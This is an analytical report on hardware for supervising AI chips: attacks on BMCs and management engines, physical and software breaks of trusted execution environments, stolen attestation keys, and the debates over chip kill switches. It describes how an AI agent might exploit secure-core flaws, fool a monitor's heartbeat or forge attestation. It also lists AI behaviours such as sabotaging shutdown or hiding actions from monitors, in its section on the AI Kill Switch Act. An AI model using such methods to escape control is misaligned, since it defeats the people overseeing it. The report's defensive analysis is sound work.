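Management processors have a long history of attacks, whereas nobody has built Petrie's security blocks and most other designs for supervising AI are too new to have a record. Most PCs and servers contain a management processor, a small second processor that has power over the main one and can run while the main one is off. Manufacturers added it so that administrators could manage machines remotely. It occupies much the same position as a secure core, although manufacturers did not intend it to police software, and attackers have taken it over without physical access to the hardware.

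### What a management processor controls

The Intel Management Engine is a small processor in the chipset that accompanies Intel's main processors. It has its own firmware and can run on standby power while the computer is off but plugged in. It helps start the computer and protects some cryptographic keys. On many business PCs it also runs Active Management Technology, which lets an administrator turn the machine on, see its screen and reinstall its software over a network.

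A baseboard management controller (BMC) does a similar job for a server. It is a complete computer on the server's circuit board, with its own processor, memory and storage, and often its own copy of Linux. In the conference talk *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), the security researcher HD Moore says that one BMC login lets a user control the server's keyboard and screen, switch its power on or off, update its firmware and choose which disk it starts from. The BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the server's own software, and runs until the server is unplugged.

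An intruder in the BMC is therefore beneath the operating system. Antivirus software runs on the main processor and cannot inspect the BMC's storage. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the intruder in place. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 on servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), survived firmware updates because it reported them as installed without installing them. HPE had released a fix four years earlier for the flaw that the attackers used, but the victims had not installed it, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*.

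Nvidia relies on BMCs in AI servers such as the DGX H100, and its security team has tested a widely used BMC firmware package. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws in the package and nine working attacks. From the BMC, the team entered the server's operating system without a password. It also confirmed that the BMC could turn off Secure Boot, which checks software at start-up. The firmware lacked several memory-error defences that ordinary software has had for years.

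### The Management Engine flaws of 2017

On 20 November 2017, Intel (2017) disclosed eight flaws in the Management Engine and two related processors. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies had reported the first three, and Intel then reviewed the firmware more widely. Five of the eight were buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. The other three let one program on the engine read data belonging to a more privileged one.

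An attacker who succeeded could run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see. The attacker could also impersonate the engine, which would make some of the computer's reports about its own security unreliable. Remote attestation depends on such reports.

According to Intel, the access an attacker needed to exploit seven of the flaws depended on whether the computer's manufacturer had locked the firmware's storage at the end of production. If it was locked, the attacker had to connect equipment to the storage chip; otherwise, control of the operating system was enough. An attacker could exploit the eighth flaw over a network, but only with an administrator's password for the engine.

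Intel did not estimate the number of computers at risk. Its list of affected processors covered eight generations of Core as well as Xeon, Atom, Pentium and Celeron models. In the older generations, only business versions with Active Management Technology had the flaws. Intel prepared corrected firmware but could not send it directly to owners, because each manufacturer had customised the engine's firmware and had to issue its own update. Intel planned no update for the two oldest versions, which it no longer supported.

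### A password check that attackers could skip

The American company AMI makes MegaRAC, BMC firmware that more than a dozen server manufacturers build into their products. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes a flaw that gave an attacker full administrative control without a password. The flaw scored 10, the maximum, on the industry's severity scale.

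The flaw arose because the BMC, under some conditions, accepted requests from its own server without a password, and an attacker elsewhere could make a request look as if it came from that server. Trusting the server is a mistake when the BMC is supervising it, because the server is the machine under suspicion, though it may seem reasonable for remote administration, where the same owner controls both machines. Eclypsium notes that both software on the server and an attacker on the network could exploit the flaw.

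The attacker could install malware, alter firmware, damage components with excessive voltage, or put the server in an endless restart loop that its owner could not stop. The attacker could also use one compromised BMC to attack others on the same management network.

Eclypsium found about 1,000 BMCs on the public internet that might have the flaw. Many more are on private networks, where they cannot be counted from outside. Network World lists Nvidia, Supermicro, Gigabyte and Huawei among the companies that use MegaRAC, while Dell was not affected because it uses its own firmware.

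Eclypsium discovered the flaw in late 2024, and AMI released a fix months later, on 11 March 2025. Each manufacturer then had to build the fix into its own update. HPE and Lenovo had done so by the time The Hacker News (2025) reported the flaw that month. Owners also had to take servers out of service to install the update.

On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Attackers were therefore exploiting the flaw no more than 106 days after AMI released its fix. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. This was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

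AMI had already fixed a very similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium could not tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or a separate change. Similarly, after Supermicro fixed a flaw in its BMCs, the security company Binarly re-examined them and in 2025 disclosed two worse flaws that could let attackers install lasting malware on servers, including those in AI data centres.

### Flaws in AI servers

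Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have a second controller, the HGX Management Controller, in addition to the BMC. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw that let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the second controller, and then run code there, tamper with data or stop the service. Its severity score was 6.7, partly because the attacker already needed high privileges. But a flaw like AMI's provides those privileges, so an attacker could combine the two flaws, and the low score would understate the risk.

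A flaw that Nvidia disclosed in July 2026 in its BlueField-3 network card is closer to the problem of supervising AI. The card runs Virtio-Net, a program that imitates an ordinary network card for the server's virtual machines. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, the flaw let an attacker write data to unintended places in memory and so run code, and it scored 9.0 for severity. Rankiteo's article of the same title reports that a user with few privileges in a virtual machine could exploit it.

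If that is right, the attacker started with roughly the access an AI agent in a rented virtual machine would have, and reached the card through a service the card is supposed to provide. The flaw weakens the assumption that a separate processor on the network card is safe from software on the server. It is not evidence that Nvidia's Sentry itself is vulnerable, because Sentry runs on the newer BlueField-4.

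Nvidia issued patches on 28 July, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026), which lists the software versions at risk but does not give the number of cards affected.

### Attacks from the supervised software

An AI model can send messages to the secure core. If the code that reads those messages has a flaw, the model or an agent acting for it might find the flaw and exploit it from inside the machine. Unlike someone who possesses the chip, the model cannot drill into it or disturb its power supply with laboratory equipment.

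Moore identifies five kinds of hardware link between BMCs and the servers they manage. Three of them let software on the server change the BMC, and neither end checks the other's identity. The software needs full control of the server's operating system but no BMC password. CIDER's timer chip, by contrast, accepts a delay only if a remote server has signed it.

Software attacks are also easy to repeat. An owner attacking Petrie's blocks would have to alter the circuits on each chip, but copying an attack on shared firmware takes almost no effort, so the first success can put every unpatched machine with the same firmware at risk.

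*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, classifies misaligned AI models as insider threats. Many of its defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but the first draft contains none designed specifically to do so.

### AI finds flaws faster than owners repair them

Moore's 2026 research shows how much AI can already help an expert look for flaws. In a month, the project used 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers. The audits produced 620 leads. Moore ended with 123 confirmed findings, including 23 of high or critical severity, and drafted 35 advisories for eight manufacturers.

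Most of the flaws require a login, but four chains of attack do not. Moore scanned BMCs and similar devices to estimate how many an attacker could take over without a password:

| | Public internet | Private company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to takeover through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open to takeover once the new findings are included | 22.9% | 29.2% |

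The devices themselves had not changed. About a fifth of those on the public internet appeared to be decoys set up to study attackers. Moore included them in the total, so the true share there was probably close to 30% as well.

Defenders can use the same methods. Moore's project used 10% of its tokens to draft advisories and 6% to develop attacks. ByteDance SE Lab's *Volcano Engine Unveils Agent Miner and BoardSentinel at Black Hat Asia 2026* (2026) describes BoardSentinel, which ByteDance's cloud business built to automate the analysis of BMC firmware. A manufacturer could run this kind of analysis before releasing a product.

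A manufacturer that checks its firmware with a single AI model could miss a weakness that an attacker's model would find. Moore gave eight models the same piece of firmware and compared their results on a list of twelve possible weaknesses. Six appeared in all eight models' results, but two appeared in only one model's.

Attackers probably have the advantage against devices already in service, because a repair still has to pass through the manufacturer and wait for downtime. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands...* (Plumb, 2026) reported in July 2026 that more than 36,000 BMCs on the internet remained vulnerable to a flaw from 2013. A secure core that supervised a capable AI would need faster repairs, since the AI might be able to search for flaws itself.

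### Holding the processor until its firmware passes

NIST's 2018 *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) group firmware defences into protection, detection and recovery. Protection means the device accepts only authenticated updates and blocks other changes. Detection means a component the firmware cannot alter checks whether the firmware or its important settings have changed. Recovery restores them from a trusted copy. iLOBleed succeeded partly because owners relied on the infected BMC to report its own version.

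Two open designs can put this guidance into practice. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped to launch in 2019, is a design for a small security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that manufacturers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an AI accelerator. A server with OpenTitan between the BMC and its stored firmware could start like this:

1. When the power comes on, OpenTitan starts from code in its own read-only memory. The BMC and the main processor stay in reset.
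2. OpenTitan reads the BMC's firmware and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. If the signature is valid, OpenTitan releases the BMC. If not, it keeps the BMC in reset while it restores a good copy.
4. Once the BMC is running, OpenTitan can block attempts to overwrite the protected firmware.

Caliptra can perform similar checks inside the chip, where nobody can swap the firmware by tampering with wires on the circuit board. The rest of the chip has to be wired to wait until these checks pass.

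Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to reject unsigned firmware even when an attacker fully controls the server. They reason that firmware implements every other protection, so anyone who can replace it can turn those protections off. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the signature check works.

A start-up check such as OpenTitan's would not have prevented the AMI attack, because the flaw was in the manufacturer's genuine firmware, which the check would have accepted. Restarting might remove an intruder who had changed nothing in storage, but the firmware would still contain the flaw, as happens when CIDER restarts outdated software. The check helps most after an attack, by preventing the intruder from keeping permanent access.

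Publishing a design lets outsiders search it for mistakes, but they may not find them in time. OpenBMC is open-source BMC software that several large manufacturers use. In September 2026, the security company runZero disclosed critical flaws in it, including one that lets attackers bypass its password check (todb, 2026).

### Less code and fewer messages

A BMC may run a web server, a user database and a program that relays the server's screen, all of which read data from outside. A secure core that only had to halt another processor would need none of them. The programming language can also rule out some kinds of mistake. Caliptra's developers wrote its firmware in Rust, which prevents most buffer overflows, the most common type of flaw in Intel's 2017 disclosure.

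Formal verification goes further, but it is practical mainly for small programs. The seL4 kernel has about 9,000 lines of code, and its original proof took roughly 20 person-years. A BMC's copy of Linux alone has millions of lines.

Proving that software meets its specification also leaves any mistakes in the specification in place. Many BMCs use a standard called IPMI, and one of its weaknesses gives strangers information that helps them guess passwords. Moore explains that the standard requires this behaviour. A BMC proven to follow the standard would therefore have the weakness.

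Owners can limit access to a BMC. Moore recommends turning off IPMI wherever the hardware allows it, closing the channel through which the server's own software can change the BMC, and giving each BMC a separate network connection so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises owners to keep BMCs off the public internet, or at least behind a restricted management network. These measures do not remove the flaws, and administrators lose some of the convenience that BMCs exist to provide.

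A secure core needs very little code to halt an AI system's processor, but to judge what an AI model is doing, it has to read large amounts of data that the model can influence. Designers could divide these jobs between two processors. A large monitor would read the data, and a very small core would control the main processor's power or reset. Apart from a regular signal that it was still running, the monitor could send the core only a request to stop. An intruder in the monitor could then cause a needless shutdown or suppress a necessary one, but could not rewrite the core. The core could also stop the main processor if the monitor crashed and its regular signal ceased, but an intruder could evade this check by keeping the signal going.

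## Physical attacks on secure processors

Limiting the messages a secure core reads makes it harder to attack through software, but gives little protection against someone with physical access to the machine. A buyer who wants to escape supervision can work on the hardware for as long as necessary, disconnect it from the network and buy spare units to practise on. After a failed attempt, the buyer often only has to restart the machine. The buyer also controls the power supply, the memory modules and the chip that stores the firmware, and the secure core may depend on all of them.

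An attacker usually has to work on one chip at a time. That limit disappears if the attacker extracts a secret key that is useful elsewhere, since anyone can copy a key.

### From voltage faults to factory backdoors

Fault injection works because a brief change in the supply voltage, or an electromagnetic pulse, can make a processor skip an instruction or corrupt a value. If this happens during a signature check, the chip may accept software it should reject.

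In a side-channel attack, the attacker records a chip's power use or radio emissions while it handles a secret key, then works out the key from the pattern, all without disrupting the chip's normal operation. Some processors report their own power use, so software can take the measurements. AMD describes one such attack, PowerHooK, which recovered parts of an encryption key from a protected virtual machine. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

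An attacker can also tap the wires between chips. A TPM on its own chip communicates with the main processor over exposed wires, which researchers have tapped to get past disk encryption. Intel and AMD also offer TPMs that run as software on a security processor inside the main chip, so those wires aren't exposed. Tapping connections within the chip would take costly probing, and Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, knew of no case in which anyone had done this to a built-in TPM.

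Circuit editing means opening the package and cutting or adding connections on the silicon. It is slow and can ruin the chip, so Petrie's design spreads its off-switches across thousands of places.

Someone involved in the chip's design or manufacture can avoid all this work. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. If the change is in the design, every chip made from that design has the backdoor. Their draft SL5 standard calls for buyers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Such tests can expose a substituted part, but a small change among billions of transistors would be much harder to find.

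### Voltage faults in AMD's security processor

AMD's recent processors all contain a small Arm core called the AMD Secure Processor. As the chip's trust anchor, it starts before the main cores and checks the firmware. On servers, it also manages Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts each customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company cannot read its memory, and it signs the attestation reports that customers use to verify that this protection is working.

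In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used voltage faults to make the secure processor in AMD's server chips accept their own signing key and run their software. They needed physical access and about $42 of equipment. They prepared a Zen 3 server, AMD's latest generation at the time, for the attack in under four hours. Only about one attempt in 500 to 800 succeeded, but the equipment kept restarting the chip and retrying, so success took 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server chips that supported SEV. It targeted start-up code in read-only memory, which AMD cannot update.

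An attacker with this access to a customer's server could install altered firmware and decrypt the customer's virtual machine. The customer's attestation check would still succeed, because altering this firmware does not change the virtual machine's measurement.

The researchers also extracted the endorsement keys that the chips use to sign attestation reports. An attacker who wanted only a key could buy any suitable AMD chip, attack it in private and use its key against customers of a server elsewhere.

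AMD had tried to limit the harm from stolen keys in SEV-SNP, the latest version of SEV. There, the signing key depends on the firmware's version number, so customers can reject reports from outdated firmware. AMD combines the versions of several components, but the principle is easier to see with one:

secret for version v = starting secret, hashed (255 − v) times

Firmware at version 10 receives a secret that the chip has hashed 245 times. Hashing it once more gives the secret for version 9, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. A flaw in old firmware should therefore expose only old keys. The Berlin researchers defeated this scheme by extracting secrets from the top of the hash chain, which let them calculate the key for every version.

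Buhren and Krachenfels suggested deriving the secret from the firmware's fingerprint, as DICE does in CIDER, instead of from its version number. An attacker's program would then receive a secret tied to its own fingerprint, which customers would not accept. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would change the signing key.

They also considered preventing the faults with a circuit that watches for voltage changes and software that repeats its important checks. But a detector might miss some voltage changes, and an electromagnetic pulse can cause errors without touching the power supply. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

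### The 2023 attack and AMD's later repairs

In 2023 Jacob and colleagues used the same weakness to attack AMD's built-in TPM. They needed two to three hours of physical access. The equipment cost roughly $200, according to TechRadar's *Some of the top AMD chips are suffering a serious security flaw*. The attack revealed a secret unique to the chip, which gave access to everything the TPM protected.

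A thief could then decrypt a laptop whose disk encryption relied on the TPM alone. Microsoft's BitLocker still gave some protection if the owner had also set a PIN, but the TPM could no longer limit guesses, so only a strong PIN might withstand guessing.

AMD's reply, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, covers Ryzen chips from the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. AMD argued that the method works only on individual units and needs prolonged access. It also said that physical attacks were outside these products' threat model, the set of attacks they are meant to resist. AMD suggested that computer manufacturers investigate a defence based on a separate security controller.

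Each chip has its own secret, so extracting one does not expose the others. This is reasonably reassuring for stolen laptops but less so for attestation, where an attacker may need only one key.

Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), a record of an AMD bulletin, reports voltage fault injection on a Zen 4 desktop chip, so the problem continued after Zen 3. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model.

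AMD has since done more for its servers than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announces updates against an attack that needs physical access and could let the attacker run code on the security processor. The updates cover server chips from the EPYC 7003 to the 9005 series, and AMD released the first in November 2025. The bulletin does not describe the attack, so it leaves unclear whether the updates stop voltage faults.

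Some attackers may not need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Zen 3 server chips.

### Tapping the memory of a protected server

Intel and AMD servers can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the server's operator should not be able to read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's SGX protects parts of a program. All three encrypt data before the processor writes it to the server's memory.

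That memory sits in removable modules. An attacker can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. The data passing through is encrypted, but on these servers the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, an attacker who learns which encrypted value means "yes" can read every later answer without the encryption key.

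SGX on older PCs did not have this weakness. Intel changed the encryption when it moved SGX to servers, where it had to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The server version also lost its protection against replay, in which an attacker substitutes old encrypted data for new.

Researchers have exploited these gaps with cheap equipment:

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory type | Reported cost | What the interposer does |
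|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | $50 | Redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data as it passes |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards new data so that old data stays in memory |

The Hacker News (2025) reported the cost of Battering RAM, an attack that affected SGX and SEV-SNP. A related attack, WireTap, recorded encrypted data in SGX servers, according to Intel (2025). Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail later worked on DDR5, so moving to the newer memory does not solve the problem.

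### What TEE.fail obtained

Earlier researchers estimated that equipment for tapping server memory cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and consider the attack within reach of computer hobbyists. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which an owner normally does. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack, but that excludes the expert work of developing it, which included learning how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules.

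Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that certifies attestation reports from an Intel server with the highest trust status. They could then produce valid-looking reports for software running on any unprotected computer. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it cannot hide the data from someone tapping the wires to memory.

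The weak encryption affects whole product lines, although each stolen key belongs to one machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors.

Both companies consider such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same response to Battering RAM. This position suits a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but not a regulator who needs proof because the operator might cheat.

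### Borrowing a genuine Nvidia report

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing, a mode that protects AI models and data while a GPU processes them. The GPU signs a report about itself, but a customer relies on the CPU for assurance that the computer controlling the GPU is also protected.

Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's attestation report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They used both reports against two applications, one for running code notebooks and the other for using a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

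Nvidia's report was genuine but described a GPU in another machine, so the researchers did not have to extract a key from a GPU. A system that checks the two reports separately can accept both without establishing that they describe the same computer.

### Why a stolen attestation key does more damage

Suppose a regulator allows a company to use 10,000 accelerators as long as each one reports that its monitoring software is running. If the company unlocks one accelerator, it escapes supervision on 0.01% of its computing power. It would still have to attack the other 9,999, and the regulator may notice that the unlocked one has stopped reporting.

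With a stolen attestation key, the company could switch off the monitoring and have another computer sign the expected reports. The regulator could not tell these reports from genuine ones, even by sending a new nonce with each request, because anyone who holds the key can sign the nonce.

How many machines a company can imitate with one stolen key depends on the regulator's checks. If the regulator accepts any valid key from the manufacturer, one stolen key might be enough to imitate all 10,000 accelerators. If it registers a different key for each machine and refuses duplicates, the company has to steal a key for every machine it wants to imitate.

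Forgery also harms honest operators. Once a regulator knows that someone has stolen a key but not which one, every report from the same product line becomes less convincing. An honest company may then have to let inspectors in to verify what it could previously prove remotely through attestation.

Revoking a stolen key works only if someone discovers the theft and the system allows revocation. Buhren and Krachenfels found that nobody could revoke the endorsement keys in AMD's original SEV or limit how long they remained valid. An update could not replace the keys because they come from secrets fixed in the chip.

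Designs for supervising AI chips differ in which secrets a physical attack could expose. A flexHEG unit signs certificates about how much computation a model used, so an attacker who stole its key could certify a forbidden model as permitted. Petrie's main type of security block holds no secret that an attacker could steal.

### New attacks in 2026

The DDRop attack exploits the lack of replay protection. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain that the processor can confirm that data is encrypted but not that it is current. If an interposer discards an update, the processor later reads the old value and decrypts it normally.

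An interposer that discards memory writes could defeat a badly designed licence counter. Suppose a secure core keeps a chip's remaining allowance in ordinary encrypted memory and reduces it from 100 operations to 99. If the interposer discards that write, the counter stays at 100. A secure core therefore needs to keep such counts inside the chip or be able to detect old data.

The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that the interposer costs under $200. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, this one works at the memory's full speed, so the attacker does not have to slow the memory and risk being noticed. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestation reports on Intel TDX and interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD servers.

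Two attacks on SEV-SNP that became public in November need no interposer. Skyfall lets someone who controls the hypervisor read data in a protected virtual machine. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attack misleads AMD's security processor during start-up, so that essential memory protections never take effect. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

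AMD is fixing Skyfall and Mior, but not TEE.fail. The Hacker News reports that AMD's listed fixes date from 12 August. AMD planned to give server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to install an update from their server's manufacturer. An owner who wanted to use Mior could skip the update, unless the regulator refused reports from servers without it.

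### How well current AI accelerators resist physical attack

The draft SL5 standard sets out what AI accelerators would need to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current commercial products fall short, partly because their threat models exclude physical attacks. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the protections that isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, so the accelerator does not control them itself.

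Blackwell's protection therefore depends partly on the CPU's TEE, the kind of component that TEE.fail broke. The GPU's memory is harder to tap than a server's main memory, because it shares a package with the processor and has no removable modules. But an attacker who compromises the CPU's TEE may not need to attack the GPU.

Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to control access to its own memory, even if an attacker has taken over the host computer. Each accelerator would hold an identity key that the host cannot read, and would encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators. Incoming data would stay encrypted until it was inside the accelerator.

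The chip has to decrypt data to compute on it, so the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores, any memory that holds unencrypted data, and the part that stores the keys. This area is much larger than a small security processor. The accelerator might erase sensitive data when it detects tampering, as a flexHEG enclosure would.

The research design Ascend-CC shows that an accelerator can isolate its memory without trusting the CPU, but such features take years to reach products. The SL5 group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available. Its assumed adversary has up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, while the TEE.fail attack needed only about $1,000.

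### When guards and inspection help

Guards and cameras are most useful against outsiders, who have to reach the server to fit an interposer. Cloud companies already control access to their buildings. Staff are harder to guard against. KU Leuven (2025) warns that maintenance workers or a government surveillance programme could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The SL5 draft would require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is near the most sensitive machines, so that a corrupt technician could not work alone.

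Guards around one data centre do not stop an attacker from extracting a key from a processor bought elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in secure places, which would make a key from a second-hand server useless. After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to introduce lists of accepted processors, or checks on location. A regulator using such a list would have to register each processor before its owner had a chance to extract the key.

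Location also matters because attestation usually covers what a machine is running, not where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. It found that an attacker could divert a connection that relies on attestation, so that a customer verified a legitimate server but sent data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

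Guards employed by the owner offer little assurance if the owner is the suspect, so inspectors would need their own seals and cameras. An inspector who visited twice a year might find an interposer still in its slot, but the owner could remove it before the visit and keep the stolen key. Continuous recording from the day of installation gives better evidence, as long as the owner cannot tamper with the cameras or move the machines out of view.

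Cameras are also of little use against Mior or the attack by Shen and Qin, because both work entirely through software. To detect them, a regulator has to check which firmware each server runs, using evidence that does not depend on the key the attacker may have stolen.

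## Disputes over who may switch a chip off

An owner who forges a report or defeats a sensor escapes supervision. The opposite danger is that whoever can stop a chip misuses that power, loses it or lets someone steal it. In a licensing scheme, the trust anchor includes the people who sign the licences, because a chip cannot check whether a refusal is justified, mistaken or malicious.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

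On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could be sold legally in China. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

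China had grounds for concern even if the H20 contained no shutdown function. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs and must obey American law, so a US order could in principle force it to add one in a later update. A Chinese buyer could decline the update but would then miss its security fixes.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have them, because a permanent control in the hardware is a single point of failure that attackers will look for and the owner cannot remove. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let officials recover users' keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

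The history of management processors supports this argument, since attackers have repeatedly taken over controls that manufacturers built for legitimate administrators. But the argument is weaker against a control that the owner holds. For example, Nvidia's own Sentry can cut an agent off from its model, and the business that runs the machine sets Sentry's rules.

### The Chip Security Act

The best-known tracking proposal in Congress was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted them.

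Supporters argue that an export ban achieves little if the government loses track of chips after their first sale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, notes that Nvidia chips have been found in Chinese military systems, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion. Tracking also appears practical. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, another of the act's backers, that the requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

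In one permitted method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. To make a distant chip look close, the owner would need a copy of its signing key on a machine near the server.

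Opponents focus on the security risks of the added code and keys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could make American chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. The risk depends on where the check runs. An intruder would gain little by compromising a program that can only sign a timed reply, but compromising one that shares privileged firmware with the rest of the chip could give access to the whole chip.

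Later versions of the act tried to meet Nvidia's objection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This wording does not forbid a kill switch, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers intact. The amendment would also give the Secretary two years to study stronger methods of preventing unauthorised use, including the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

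Under this version, a chip that failed its check would keep working. The final rules could require someone to report the failure to the Commerce Department, after a reasonable time for repairs. The Secretary could also accept site visits or signed inventories instead of a technical check. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes that the visits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could hide the evidence.

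Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the act on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, negotiators included it in the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The act was not yet law on 9 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) explains that the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers.

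### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are. Other proposals in 2026 concerned who could shut down the AI running on them.

In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that officials had to improvise with a trade measure that let them choose only between doing nothing and forcing a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create a dedicated procedure.

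The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down completely. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

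The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage
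- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires serious harm. Read literally, the fourth could include an agent that changed a safety setting to finish a routine task. The order would still have to be proportionate to the incident, which leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto.

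A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than even the lower penalty, but that penalty would matter little to a company earning a hundred times as much.

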